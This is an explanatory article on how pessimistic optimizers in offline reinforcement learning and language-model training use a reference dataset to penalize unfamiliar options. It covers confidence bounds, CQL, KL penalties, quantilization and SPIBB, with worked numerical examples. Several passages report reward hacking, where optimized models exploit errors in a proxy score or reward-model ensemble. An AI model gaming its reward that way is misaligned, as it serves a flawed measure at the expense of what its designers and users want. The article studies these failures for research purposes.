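# How the reference dataset defines familiarity for conservative optimizers

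## What does it mean for a cautious optimizer to find an option familiar?

A pessimistic optimizer ranks its options by a cautious estimate of their value, which is lower where data are scarce. Machine-learning researchers build such systems for settings where trial and error is too dangerous or expensive. A hospital cannot let a program test treatments on patients to find out which ones fail, but the program can learn from the hospital's years of records of treatments and outcomes. Developers of language models use a related kind of caution when they train a model to earn high scores and penalize it for drifting away from an earlier model. Both approaches favor options that past data support. An option's familiarity is how well a record of past behavior, called the reference dataset, supports it, as measured by a given method.

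### Why the highest score is often wrong

Most optimizing systems work on a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what their designers want. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example in which a text generator has three possible answers to a prompt. Two are common, at 49% each, and their true acceptability is 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has an acceptability of 0.4. The training score mixes acceptability with an irrelevant feature that is strong in the rare answer, so the three answers score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The score ranks the two common answers correctly and would probably satisfy anyone who checked it on ordinary output, but a system that maximizes it will always give the rare answer, which is the worst of the three.

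Trained systems show the same pattern. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes experiments in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimized against an imperfect reward model, a model trained on human judgments to score a system's outputs. Past a certain point, further optimization lowered performance, as measured by a stronger reward model.

How bad this gets depends on how common extreme errors and extreme true values are. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) models optimization as considering only options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold. In the strong form of the law, the expected true value falls to its minimum as the threshold rises. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), more optimization still helps if very large proxy errors are rarer than very large true values, but it can do harm if they are more common. One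 response is to limit what the optimizer can do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable maximizer causes catastrophe unless an astronomical amount of information goes into specifying its proxy, while a suitably constrained one can still improve on the present. Pessimism instead leaves the system's capability unchanged and lowers the scores of options that the data support poorly.

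Overestimation also arises when the score has no built-in flaw. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimate will on average disappoint, even if every estimate is unbiased. EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* entry reproduces their illustration, in which three alternatives are all worth zero and each gets an independent, unbiased, normally distributed estimate with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever selects that option expects 0.85 on average and gets nothing. With thirty alternatives, the figure is about 2.04. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the paper's simulation results, confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart.

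The selected option may still be the right one even if its estimate is inflated, as *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who published on the same bias in 2007, points out. This is less reassuring when some options have far less data than others. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where the best option always gives a reward of 0.5, while each rival gives 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. The record consists almost entirely of the best option, with perhaps a single trial of a given rival. If that trial happened to give a reward of 1, the rival has a perfect average and ranks above the best option. With ten rivals, each tried once, the chance that at least one looks perfect is about 94%. A longer record doesn't necessarily fix this. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove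 that, for any record of 500 entries or more, there are problems in which the best option accounts for over 90% of the choices and picking the option with the highest average still loses nearly 0.3 in expected reward.

### What the record contains

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from a fixed record of actions and outcomes, with no new trials. A typical entry in the record lists a situation, the action somebody took, the reward that followed and the next situation.

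The behavior policy is the people or systems whose choices produced the reference dataset, treated as a single rule for choosing actions. That single rule is often a useful fiction. In *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, Yin, Wang and Wang (2025) do not assume that the learner knows the behavior policy, and they note that historical data may come from many sources. In a hospital's records, the behavior policy would reflect the choices of many doctors, the drugs in stock and the guidelines that applied that year.

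Support is the set of situations and actions to which the reference distribution gives a probability above zero. An option is either in the support or not, however likely it is. Support depends on the process that generated the data, so an option can be in the support but missing from the data. If the behavior policy picks an action once in a thousand choices on average, a dataset of 100 choices will lack that action about nine times in ten.

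Coverage is the degree to which the data sample the situations and actions that a given policy would reach. Theorists measure it by dividing how often the policy would visit each combination of situation and action by how often that combination appears in the data, then taking the largest ratio. In the simplest setting, with one situation and several options, the ratio for a policy that always chooses the best option is 1 divided by that option's share of the data. If the behavior policy chose the best option half the time, the ratio is 2, and if it chose it once in a hundred times, the ratio is 100. Yin and colleagues rank the usual coverage assumptions by strength. The strongest requires the behavior policy to give some probability to every action in every situation that any policy could reach, which few real datasets would satisfy. The weakest requires a nonzero probability only for the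 situations and actions that one optimal policy would reach.

### Subtracting a margin for uncertainty

An option's lower confidence bound is its estimated value minus a margin for uncertainty. A pessimistic optimizer picks the option with the highest lower bound. In the standard versions, the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, because random error in an average shrinks at that rate. Halving the margin therefore takes four times the data. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, add a factor for the number of options and the desired level of confidence.

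Systems that can run new trials often add the margin instead of subtracting it, which draws them toward options with little data. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, describe optimism as leaving the current data distribution and pessimism as staying within it.

Why does subtraction help? Suppose the margins are wide enough that every true value lies within one margin of its estimate.

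- The chosen option is worth at least its own lower bound.
- Its lower bound is at least as high as that of the best option, or the rule would have picked the best option instead.
- The best option's lower bound sits at most two margins below its true value: one because the estimate may be too low, and one because the rule subtracts a margin.

The loss is therefore at most twice the best option's margin, regardless of any lucky results among rarely tried options. If the best option is itself rare in the record, Jiang and Xie point out that, by the same reasoning, the system can still compete with any other option that has a good average and a narrow margin.

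This guarantee depends on how well the dataset covers the best option. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, the amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the coverage ratio, so a behavior policy that chose the best option once in a hundred times requires about fifty times as much data as one that chose it half the time. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that the resulting policy avoids poorly documented regions even if the true value there might be high.

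There is also a more basic objection. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) holds the number of trials per option fixed and judges each rule by its shortfall in the worst-case problem. By that standard, pessimistic, greedy and optimistic rules are all close to the best possible. Pessimism does better only if good options tend to be the well-documented ones. That is an assumption about the people who made the record, and the trial counts can't confirm it.

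### The same averages with two different records

In this example, options A and B have outcomes scored from 0 to 1, and the margin is exactly 1 divided by the square root of the number of trials. In the first record, A has a mean of 0.60 from 400 trials and B has a mean of 0.75 from 4 trials. The second record has the same means but swaps the trial counts.

| Record | Option | Mean score | Trials | Margin | Lower bound |
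|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 0.60 | 400 | 0.05 | **0.55** |
| First | B | 0.75 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Second | A | 0.60 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Second | B | 0.75 | 400 | 0.05 | **0.70** |

A wins on the first record and B on the second. The means never changed, only the record did.

The first verdict is reasonable. If the outcomes were simple successes and failures, B's mean of 0.75 would be three successes in four trials, and an option that works half the time has a 5 in 16 chance of doing at least that well. But the verdict may still be wrong, because B may be as good as it looks. If its mean stayed the same, B would tie at 25 trials and win from the 26th, but a system confined to a fixed record cannot run those trials.

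Suppose A and B are drugs, and the two records come from hospitals with similar patients. One hospital stocked A because a supplier offered a discount, and the other stocked B. With the same rule and the same averages, the program recommends A at the first hospital and B at the second. The recommendations differ because the hospitals bought different drugs, and the program has no information about why they did.

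The choice also depends on the size of the penalty. On the first record, a designer who multiplied the margin by anything less than one third would get B. Rashidinejad and colleagues work out both extremes for their version of the rule. As the weight on the penalty falls toward zero, the rule picks the option with the highest average, and as the weight grows without limit, it picks the option that appears most often in the record, regardless of results. They assign an option with no trials an average of 0 and a penalty of 1, which gives it a score of −1 on a scale where actual outcomes run from 0 to 1.

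### Familiar to whom, and by what measure

A familiar option is one that is well represented in this record under this measure, but it need not be a good one. Chen and colleagues write that the algorithm effectively "trusts" the dataset's preference, and that this works if the people or systems behind the data chose well. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that if the behavior policy chose the best option more than half the time, copying the most frequent choice finds it with an error that shrinks exponentially as the record grows, but that copying can fail completely if the policy chose it less than half the time.

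A familiar option can still be unsafe. The averages reflect only the outcomes that somebody measured, so a drug with 400 trials and an unrecorded side effect still gets a margin of 0.05. A familiar option can also be atypical of humanity. Four hundred trials in one hospital reflect that hospital's habits, and more data from the same hospital would describe those habits more precisely without being more representative of people elsewhere.

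An option's familiarity also depends on how it is measured. Suppose all 400 trials of drug A involved mild cases. A method that pools every case counts 400 trials. A method that keeps a separate count for each situation, as Rashidinejad and colleagues do when there is more than one situation, counts 400 for mild cases and none for severe ones, so for severe cases A is as unfamiliar as a drug nobody has ever prescribed. Other methods describe situations and actions by their features and check whether the data cover the relevant combinations of features. Jiang and Xie show that under such a measure a policy can have good coverage even if the data lack some of the exact situations and actions it would reach. In language-model training, familiarity is usually measured against a reference policy, often a model fitted to the reference dataset, and an output is familiar if that model assigns it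 a high probability. By that measure, the rare answer in the text-generator example, at 2%, is much less familiar than the two common ones, and a strong enough penalty on departures from the reference policy would keep the system from settling on it.

A system that ranks options by familiarity inherits the habits of the people in the record, because it gives a small margin to whatever they did often, whether or not they had a good reason. It can also inherit their errors, since it cannot distinguish a mistake that they repeated 400 times and scored as a success from a sound choice with the same score and count. Finally, it inherits the record's uneven coverage of groups, so an option may be well supported for people who appear often in the data but close to unknown for those who seldom do.

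## How do different methods turn a dataset into a penalty on novelty?

How much a dataset affects a system's behavior depends on the formula that turns the data into a penalty. Some formulas use the number of times an option appears, others use its share of the data, and others use a trained model to estimate how closely the option resembles the data. These formulas can assign very different penalties to the same option, especially one that never appears in the data.

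### Counting past trials

The drug example used a lower confidence bound for a single choice. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) introduced pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), which extends the idea to a sequence of choices, such as a course of treatment.

The algorithm works backward from the last step. For each combination of situation and action, it estimates the reward from the data and subtracts a penalty. The highest penalized value among the available actions becomes the value of that situation. One step earlier, the algorithm adds the value of the situation that followed to the immediate reward, averages over the recorded cases and subtracts another penalty. If it keeps separate statistics for every combination, the formula is:

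cautious value = estimated reward, now and later − c / √(count + 1)

Here c sets the strength of the penalty, and any value below zero becomes zero.

Each step's cautious value feeds into the value of the step before it, so the penalty also reaches well-documented actions. Suppose treatments A and B each average an immediate reward of 0.5 over 400 trials. After A, the best-looking follow-up averages 0.9 over 4 trials. After B, it averages 0.6 over 400 trials. The plain totals are 1.4 for A and 1.1 for B. Subtracting a margin of 1 divided by the square root of the count from each average, as in the drug example, lowers A's total to 0.85 and B's to 1.00. The algorithm therefore chooses B, because A's follow-up has only 4 trials.

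For an action with no trials, the formula subtracts the full penalty c from an estimate of zero, and the floor then raises the result back to zero. Zero is the lowest possible value, but an action with a few poor results can also receive it. If every action in a situation has a value of zero, the formula doesn't favor the ones that people took.

The size of c depends on the proof used to derive it. In Jin and colleagues' general analysis, c grows with the number of features that describe a situation and action. When each combination of situation and action has separate statistics, each is its own feature, so ten situations with five actions each make fifty features. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) analyzes a version for separate statistics whose penalty is on the order of the number of steps divided by the square root of the count. Both penalties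 come with a guarantee, but in this example this one is about one-fiftieth the size of Jin and colleagues', ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Lowering the value of actions outside the data

Counts are of little use when situations rarely repeat. A robot's camera may never produce the same image twice, so nearly every count would be one or zero. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) proposed an algorithm for such settings that needs no counts. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action in each situation. It adds a term to the usual training objective, which fits the network to recorded rewards. The added term lowers the estimated values of actions the new policy favors and raises those of actions in the dataset.

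The effect is easiest to see with an exact table of values and no sampling error. Each update then comes to:

new value = usual estimate − α × (policy's share / record's share − 1)

The "share" is the probability of an action in a given situation, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose doctors chose one treatment 2% of the time and their usual treatment 98% of the time, and the new policy would choose each half the time. The ratio for the rare treatment is 25, so with α at 0.01 the update lowers its estimated value by 0.24. The ratio for the usual treatment is about 0.51, so its estimated value rises by 0.005. CQL can therefore overestimate a familiar action. Kumar and colleagues guarantee that, for a large enough α, the policy's estimated average value does not exceed its true value, but this bound does not hold for each action separately.

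*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies this average reduction, without approximation error, as the Pearson chi-squared divergence, a standard statistical distance between the policy and the behavior policy. It is zero if the policy copies the behavior policy exactly, so copying bad decisions incurs no penalty, although their poor recorded outcomes still count against them.

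The ratio doesn't depend on the amount of data. An action with 2 entries out of 100 has the same share as one with 200 out of 10,000. Kumar and colleagues show that the α needed for their guarantee falls as the dataset grows, so more data allows a weaker penalty, but someone has to lower α.

An action that never appears has a share of zero, so the ratio is undefined. The main theorems assume that this doesn't happen. In the practical version, the training term still lowers the action's value whenever the network assigns it a high one, and no recorded entry raises it again. If the values were stored in a table, this one would keep falling, ever more slowly. In a neural network, the same parameters determine the values of many actions, so the result also depends on which recorded actions the network represents as similar. CQL applies this pressure only in situations that appear in the data,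 but Kumar and colleagues note that a policy may still meet unfamiliar situations when deployed.

In their 2020 experiments, penalizing a ratio worked better than copying the record. On a simulated hopping robot, with a record that mixed expert and random behavior, CQL scored 110.5 and copying scored 10.1, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level. The formula suggests that CQL did better because it penalizes a policy only mildly for imitating the expert alone. If the expert supplied half the entries, such a policy would have a ratio of about 2 on the expert's actions. If the expert supplied a tenth, the ratio would be about 10. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that CQL's performance on two similar tasks fell as the proportion of random data rose.

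### Charging for departures from a reference policy

In language-model training, according to Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, the reference policy is typically the model after supervised fine-tuning, a stage in which it learns to imitate example answers. Further training then maximizes:

average reward − β × average of log(new probability / reference probability)

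Both averages are taken over the new model's own outputs. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and β sets how heavily it penalizes departures from the reference. With β at 0.5, the penalty is 0.35 for always giving an answer that the reference gives half the time, and 1.96 for always giving one that the reference gives 2% of the time.

This objective has an exact solution, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out in their survey of the field. The new probability of each answer is proportional to:

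reference probability × exp(reward / β)

When a prompt has two possible answers whose rewards differ by 1 and β is 0.5, the reward multiplies the better answer's odds by exp(2), or about 7.4. If the better answer's probability under the reference was 2%, its odds rise from 2:98 to 14.8:98, which is a probability of about 13%. If it was 50%, the odds rise from 1:1 to 7.4:1, or about 88%. The table adds two other values of β.

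| Reference probability of the better answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 5% | 13% | 53% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |

The better answer has a reward advantage of 1 in every row. With β at 0.5, the 2% answer would need an advantage of nearly 3 to reach 88%.

The same arithmetic can prevent a serious mistake. In the earlier text-generator example, a pure maximizer always gives the worst answer. With a KL penalty and β at 0.5, that answer's probability would rise only from 2% to about 2.4%. It would become more likely than the best answer only if β fell below about 0.006. The formula depends only on an answer's reward and reference probability, so it treats a rare excellent answer and a rare exploit the same way.

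Wu and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no answer's probability can rise or fall by more than a factor of exp(1/β). This limit also applies to familiar bad answers, so in the 50% row, with β at 0.5, the worse answer still appears 12% of the time. An answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero however high its reward. But a neural language model gives nearly every string some small probability, so in practice the reference probability of an answer that never appeared in the data is the model's extrapolation, which may be poor far from the data.

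Wu and colleagues prove that the plain reward estimate is enough in their setting, where the system learns from comparisons between pairs of answers. The designer doesn't need a lower confidence bound, even though the KL penalty doesn't measure how uncertain the estimate is. Halving the error takes about twice as much data, compared with four times as much in ordinary offline reinforcement learning. This is because the bounded factor prevents a chance error in the reward estimate from moving the policy far from the reference.

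This result has two limits. It compares the policy only with the best policy under the KL penalty, which may be much worse than the best policy without it. In the version for systems that keep collecting data, the error bound also contains the factor exp(1/β), which is about 7 when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. The bound therefore becomes weaker as the policy is tied less closely to the reference.

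### Disagreement among reward models

To allow for uncertainty about the reward itself, developers can train several reward models and penalize answers on which they disagree. One common formula is:

cautious score = mean score − k × standard deviation of the scores

Another formula takes the lowest score from any of the models. If three models score an answer 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the mean is 0.5 and the lowest score is 0.1. If all three score it 0.8, neither formula lowers the score.

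The data affect this penalty indirectly, through disagreement among separately trained models. The models should converge on the right score where human judgments determine it, but random differences in training can lead them to different guesses where the judgments leave it open. The penalty uses the spread of those guesses as a proxy for novelty. An answer unlike anything in the data therefore gets a large penalty if the models extrapolate differently, but none if they extrapolate in the same way.

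Reward models often extrapolate in the same way. If the people who compared answers tended to prefer long ones, every model trained on those comparisons will tend to reward length, and all of them will overrate a long, empty answer. Models that start from the same pretrained network also inherit its representation of which texts are similar, so they may all match a text that nobody judged to the same familiar texts and make the same error.

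The spread of the models' scores does not measure the error they all share. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part and a part of its own, and that the two are independent, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.1. The models' scores will typically differ by about 0.1, but the typical error is about 0.32. Averaging five models lowers it only to about 0.30. More models would shrink the individual part further but leave the shared part unchanged.

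*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested such ensembles on language models, both in training and in choosing among finished answers. Ensembles did better than single reward models. Those whose members came from different pretraining runs generalized better than those whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seed, which fits the explanation about shared starting networks. But even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting errors in the reward model. Several kinds survived because every member made similar errors.

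Kumar and colleagues had found a related weakness in reinforcement learning. In the tasks they checked, the lowest of several value estimates still tended to be higher than the policy's actual return, while CQL's estimates were lower.

### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, proposed a way to limit the damage from a bad score without detecting where the score is wrong. Her abstract, in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system whose task is to win money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A maximizer would choose whatever action wins the most. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution that its designers trust, such as a model of what people would do, ranks the actions by score and samples at random from the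 top fraction q. The formula is:

new probability = base probability / q, within the top fraction; zero elsewhere

An action that straddles the cutoff gets only the part of its probability that lies above it.

In the text-generator example, suppose the base distribution is the original one, with shares of 49%, 49% and 2%. If q is 0.5, the top half contains all of the worst answer's 2% and 48 of the best answer's 49 percentage points. Doubling these gives probabilities of 4% and 96%. The average true acceptability is then 0.88, compared with 0.74 for the base distribution and 0.4 for the maximizer. If q is 0.1, the worst answer's probability rises to 20% and the average acceptability falls to 0.80. If q is 0.02 or lower, the quantilizer always gives the worst answer, as the maximizer does.

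The formula makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the base distribution. If harm is never negative, expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be from sampling the base distribution. Suppose the base distribution leads to a disaster once in a million choices. With q at 0.1, the quantilizer leads to one at most once in 100,000 choices, even if disasters score very highly. If the base distribution leads to a disaster once in a hundred choices and q is 0.01, the bound allows a disaster every time.

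This holds however wrong the score is, even if designers don't know which actions are harmful. But they need to know that the base distribution's harm would be acceptable when multiplied by 1/q, which depends on where they got the distribution. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* goes through Taylor's proof that quantilizing achieves the highest expected score among all policies that keep the same cap on the probability ratio. When q is 1, quantilizing imitates the base distribution.

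The KL solution also limits the probability ratio, so it implies a similar bound. With rewards between 0 and 1, expected harm is at most exp(1/β) times that of the reference policy, or about 7 times when β is 0.5. Scaling up the rewards loosens this bound, but it doesn't affect a quantilizer's bound, because a quantilizer uses only the ranking of the actions.

Repeated choices weaken both bounds. If a system quantilizes three choices in a row with q at 0.1, a particular sequence can become 1,000 times as likely as in the base distribution. This matters when individually harmless steps cause harm together. Quantilizing over whole plans would limit the increase to a factor of 10, but designers would then need a trustworthy distribution of whole plans.

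An action that the base distribution never produces has zero probability here too. Sample size has no direct role, because the proof takes the base distribution as given. If designers estimate that distribution from data, errors in the estimate carry over into the result, and the bound applies to the estimated distribution.

### Copying a baseline where data are thin

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) presents a method, SPIBB for short, that uses counts to decide where a system may depart from existing practice. Designers supply a baseline policy and a minimum count. In each situation, the rule is:

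- Below the minimum count, an action keeps exactly the probability that the baseline gives it.
- All the remaining probability goes to whichever well-documented action has the highest estimated value.

Suppose the baseline chose treatment A 70 times out of 100, B 25 times and C 5 times, and the minimum count is 10, the value that *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) used in its experiments. C is below the minimum, so it keeps its 5% probability whether all five patients recovered or all five died. If B has a higher estimated value than A, B goes from 25% to 95%. A variant of the method can take probability away from C if C's estimated value is poor, but the variant has no theoretical guarantee of safety.

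Under SPIBB, an action with no data also keeps its baseline probability. If the baseline policy would choose it 1% of the time, the new policy does too. This is the main difference from PEVI, which gives such an action the lowest possible value. In a situation with no data, SPIBB reproduces the baseline, whereas PEVI gives every action the same value and so doesn't determine which one to choose.

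The method guarantees, with high probability, that the new policy is not much worse than the baseline. This does not establish whether the baseline was good. Raising the minimum count strengthens the guarantee but leaves less room for improvement. If the minimum exceeded every count, the method would return the baseline unchanged.

Many records don't include the policy behind the choices. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) extends the guarantee to baselines estimated from the same data. In its experiments, SPIBB with an estimated baseline usually performed about as well as the true baseline policy. But if the estimate is each action's share of the record, a treatment that a doctor would have used once in a thousand cases gets a probability of zero if it happens not to appear in the data.

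### Competing with what the data cover

PEVI's guarantee extends to sequences of choices the result that a cautious choice loses at most twice the best option's margin. Jin and colleagues prove that, if the penalties are large enough to cover the estimation errors, the learned policy falls short of the best policy by at most twice the sum of the penalties the best policy would meet along its route. Penalties on other routes don't affect the bound. As with single choices, the learner also competes with any other policy that the data cover well. Theorists call this a guarantee under single-policy coverage, because good coverage of one policy is enough to compete with it.

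Suppose a treatment has three steps, and policy P has a true value of 2.0 with 400 trials behind each step. With a margin of 0.05 per step, the learned policy must be worth at least 2.0 minus twice the total margin of 0.15, or 1.7. Policy Q has a higher true value, 2.5, but one of its steps has only 4 trials and a margin of 0.5. Its margins total 0.6, so the guarantee based on Q is only 2.5 minus 1.2, or 1.3, which is weaker than the guarantee based on P. If nobody had ever tried one of Q's steps, there would be no guarantee of how close the learned policy comes to Q. The learned policy might still do well, but only if the documented options happen to be good.

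A different algorithm can't remove this limit in general. For any algorithm, Jin and colleagues construct a problem and a dataset where the shortfall is at least a constant times the uncertainty over the states and actions the best policy visits. The dataset lacks the information needed to identify the better policy.

The guarantee allows the system to do better than the people in the record. If they often made a poor choice and occasionally a good one, the poor choice's high count doesn't affect the bound, as long as the good choice also has enough trials.

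Jin and colleagues allow the data collector to choose actions in any way, even adversarially, as long as outcomes depend only on the recorded situation and action and follow the same rules as in the setting where the policy will operate. A hospital's records could easily break that condition. If doctors gave drug A to patients who looked stronger, and nobody recorded this, A's average would be too high, and its margin would still shrink with every new patient.

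Probabilities can replace counts in such guarantees. In *Policy learning "without" overlap*, Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022) study single-step decisions and subtract a margin from the estimated value of a whole policy. They divide each recorded outcome by the probability that the data collector would choose that action, so an outcome from an action with a 2% probability gets a weight of 50. Large weights make an estimate noisy and widen its margin. The learned policy comes close to the best one if the data collector gave the best policy's actions a reasonable probability, even if the probabilities of other actions shrink toward zero. The method requires knowing those probabilities, which is realistic when a program chose the actions but much less so when doctors did.

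Not every method that uses a reference policy has this kind of guarantee. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. According to Raheja and Pochhi, DPO needs data that cover every policy the model might adopt, whereas reinforcement learning that generates new answers during training needs coverage only of the best policy. They add that the KL constraint in DPO holds only at the exact solution, so it doesn't keep the model near the reference policy during training.

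### Counts, probabilities and similarity

A count measures how much evidence there is about an option, while a probability measures how typical the option is. An option with 2 entries out of 100 in one record and 200 out of 10,000 in another has a simple count margin of 0.71 in the first and 0.07 in the second. Its share is 2% in both, so the KL formula gives it the same 13% in the earlier example, even though the larger record contains a hundred times as much evidence. With a count penalty, an optimizer could eventually adopt a rare but excellent option as trials accumulated. With a KL penalty, more data of the same kind would not reduce the option's disadvantage unless someone lowered β.

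Duplicating every entry in a record doubles all the counts and shrinks the margins by about 30% without adding any evidence, but it leaves the shares unchanged. Duplicating only one option's entries raises both its count and its share, so both measures treat it as more familiar.

Either measure also depends on what the method counts as one option. Jiang and Xie give an example with a single situation and two actions, which the behavior policy chooses between at random. Each action makes up half the data, so a moderate amount of data is enough to evaluate both. But some methods compare whole sequences of actions. A policy that always takes the first action is twice as likely as the behavior policy to take it at each step, so over twenty steps it is about a million times as likely to produce that sequence. These methods therefore count the policy as extremely unfamiliar, even though each action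 it takes is common in the data.

A system can use data about one option to judge a similar one. Jin and colleagues give a version of PEVI that describes each option by a list of features and assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in them. The penalty is small if the recorded options together cover an option's features. Suppose the dataset has 100 trials of a full dose of drug A, 100 trials of a full dose of drug B and none of any combination. With one feature for each drug's dose, a full dose of either drug has a penalty of about 0.10c. Half a dose of both has a penalty of about 0.07c, so a combination that is missing from the data counts as more familiar than either drug alone. This lower penalty is correct if the linear assumption holds, because the combination's effect would be the average of two well-measured effects. If the drugs interact, it could be dangerously wrong. An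 unrecorded third drug with its own feature would get the full penalty c.

In PEVI, designers choose the features or a similarity formula, and other people can inspect that choice. Neural networks learn during training which inputs to treat as similar. This learned similarity determines the probability a reference model assigns to a sentence it has never seen, whether reward models give that sentence similar scores, and how far CQL's lowered values spread to neighboring actions. A hospital could list the drug combinations missing from its records, but it would have no comparable list of which missing combinations a network treats as familiar.

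## Can the dataset determine behavior even when the stated goal is wrong?

The methods described so far all combine a score with a penalty that comes from data. If the penalty is strong enough, the data may determine most of what the system does. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) tested this by making the score uninformative. It set every recorded reward in a popular set of offline benchmarks to zero or to the dataset's average. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) reported that on many such benchmarks the agents did about as well as with the true rewards, or better. The 2021 paper's explanation was that many offline algorithms behave much like copying, so they don't need rewards if the dataset contains only expert behavior. But this can't explain agents that perform much better than the behavior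 in the dataset they learned from.

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents can behave well even when trained with wrong rewards, and proposed an explanation. They used three wrong rewards: zero everywhere, a random number between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. One test used the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The true reward encourages it to stay upright and move forward, while the reversed reward penalizes both. In a dataset of mediocre hopping, the robot scored 44.3 and stayed up for 457 steps on average. An agent trained on this dataset with the reversed reward scored 91.5 and stayed up for 998 of 1,000 steps. With the true reward, the same algorithm scored 84.8.

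### A grid with lava and a key

In a small example of this, an agent on a five-by-five grid has 20 steps, and at each one it can step forward, turn left or turn right. The reward is 1 for reaching a key, -1 for touching lava and -0.01 for every other move. Once the agent reaches the key, it stays there until the 20 steps are over.

The dataset contains 100 identical perfect runs to the key and 400 identical runs into the lava. Li and colleagues ended a run when the agent touched lava, and would have ended it one step early if the agent had failed to reach the key. Only successful runs therefore last all 20 steps.

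A program that copies the most common action in each situation walks into the lava and gets a return of −1.19. PEVI, the count-based algorithm that works backward from the last step, gets the best possible return, 0.92, with the true reward and with all three wrong ones.

Li and colleagues changed PEVI in one important way. In the original version, an action with no data can tie with a recorded one. Their version gives missing actions a value below any return that a run could earn. Suppose that the penalty strength c is 1, every reward is zero and the lava ended the failed runs after five steps:

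- The record contains no actions after the lava, so the algorithm gives that point the lowest allowed value. With 15 steps left, this is −16.
- The steps leading to the lava have 400 trials each, so their margins are only 0.05. The lava route comes to about −16 in total.
- The steps leading to the key, and those spent there, have at least 100 trials each. Their margins are at most 0.1, so the key route comes to about −2.

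With the reversed reward, the lava gives 1 and the key gives −1. The totals are then about −16 for the lava and −3 for the key, so the algorithm still chooses the key. The information that it should avoid lava comes from the researchers' rule for ending a run, not from the reward.

### Staying inside the record

Li and colleagues generalize the example into a theorem. Suppose that an agent pays a cost of 1 whenever it takes an action in a situation where that combination is outside the data's support, and nothing otherwise. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves this problem:

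maximize the recorded reward, subject to an expected total cost of zero

This constraint follows from how pessimistic algorithms handle missing data, without anyone writing it in explicitly. Many reward functions match the dataset and differ only outside it, and one of them imposes a huge penalty for leaving it. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm has to do nearly as well as any well-covered policy under all of these reward functions, including that one, so it must stay within the dataset. Li and colleagues call this the "survival instinct", although the agent doesn't need to want to survive. They show that several algorithms have this property, but their proofs don't cover CQL.

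The constraint applies to the whole route. An algorithm that copies a recorded action at every step can still reach a state with no recorded next action, as in the lava example. A pessimistic algorithm that plans ahead avoids actions that lead to such states.

Whether it is good to stay within the dataset's coverage depends on the dataset. Li and colleagues say a dataset has a positive data bias if every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem, under any of the wrong rewards considered, performs almost as well as the best policy when both are measured by the true reward. The strength of the bias is 1/ε, where ε is the largest shortfall, and it is infinite if there is no shortfall.

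According to the theorem, if the record covers the best policy and has a positive bias, then with enough data and pessimism the learned policy falls short of the best one by little more than ε and rarely leaves the record's support. An agent can therefore do well if either the reward is correct or the record has a strong positive bias. Much of this follows from the definition of positive bias, because if every policy that stays inside the record is good, an agent that stays inside must do well. The more substantial result is that pessimism keeps the agent inside. Whether a real record has a positive bias has to be tested empirically.

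Li and colleagues describe three ways a bias can arise. The wrong reward may happen to rank the policies within the dataset the same way the true reward does. The dataset may come entirely from an optimal policy, so that any departure from that policy leaves the support. Or the dataset may have a length bias, meaning that longer runs are better, as in the lava example.

A skilled behavior policy is not enough to guarantee good behavior when the reward is wrong. If an expert makes a terrible choice once in a thousand cases, that choice is in the support, and with enough data a wrong reward could make the agent choose it every time. An agent that copied the expert's probabilities would choose it only as rarely as the expert did.

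### Results on simulated robots

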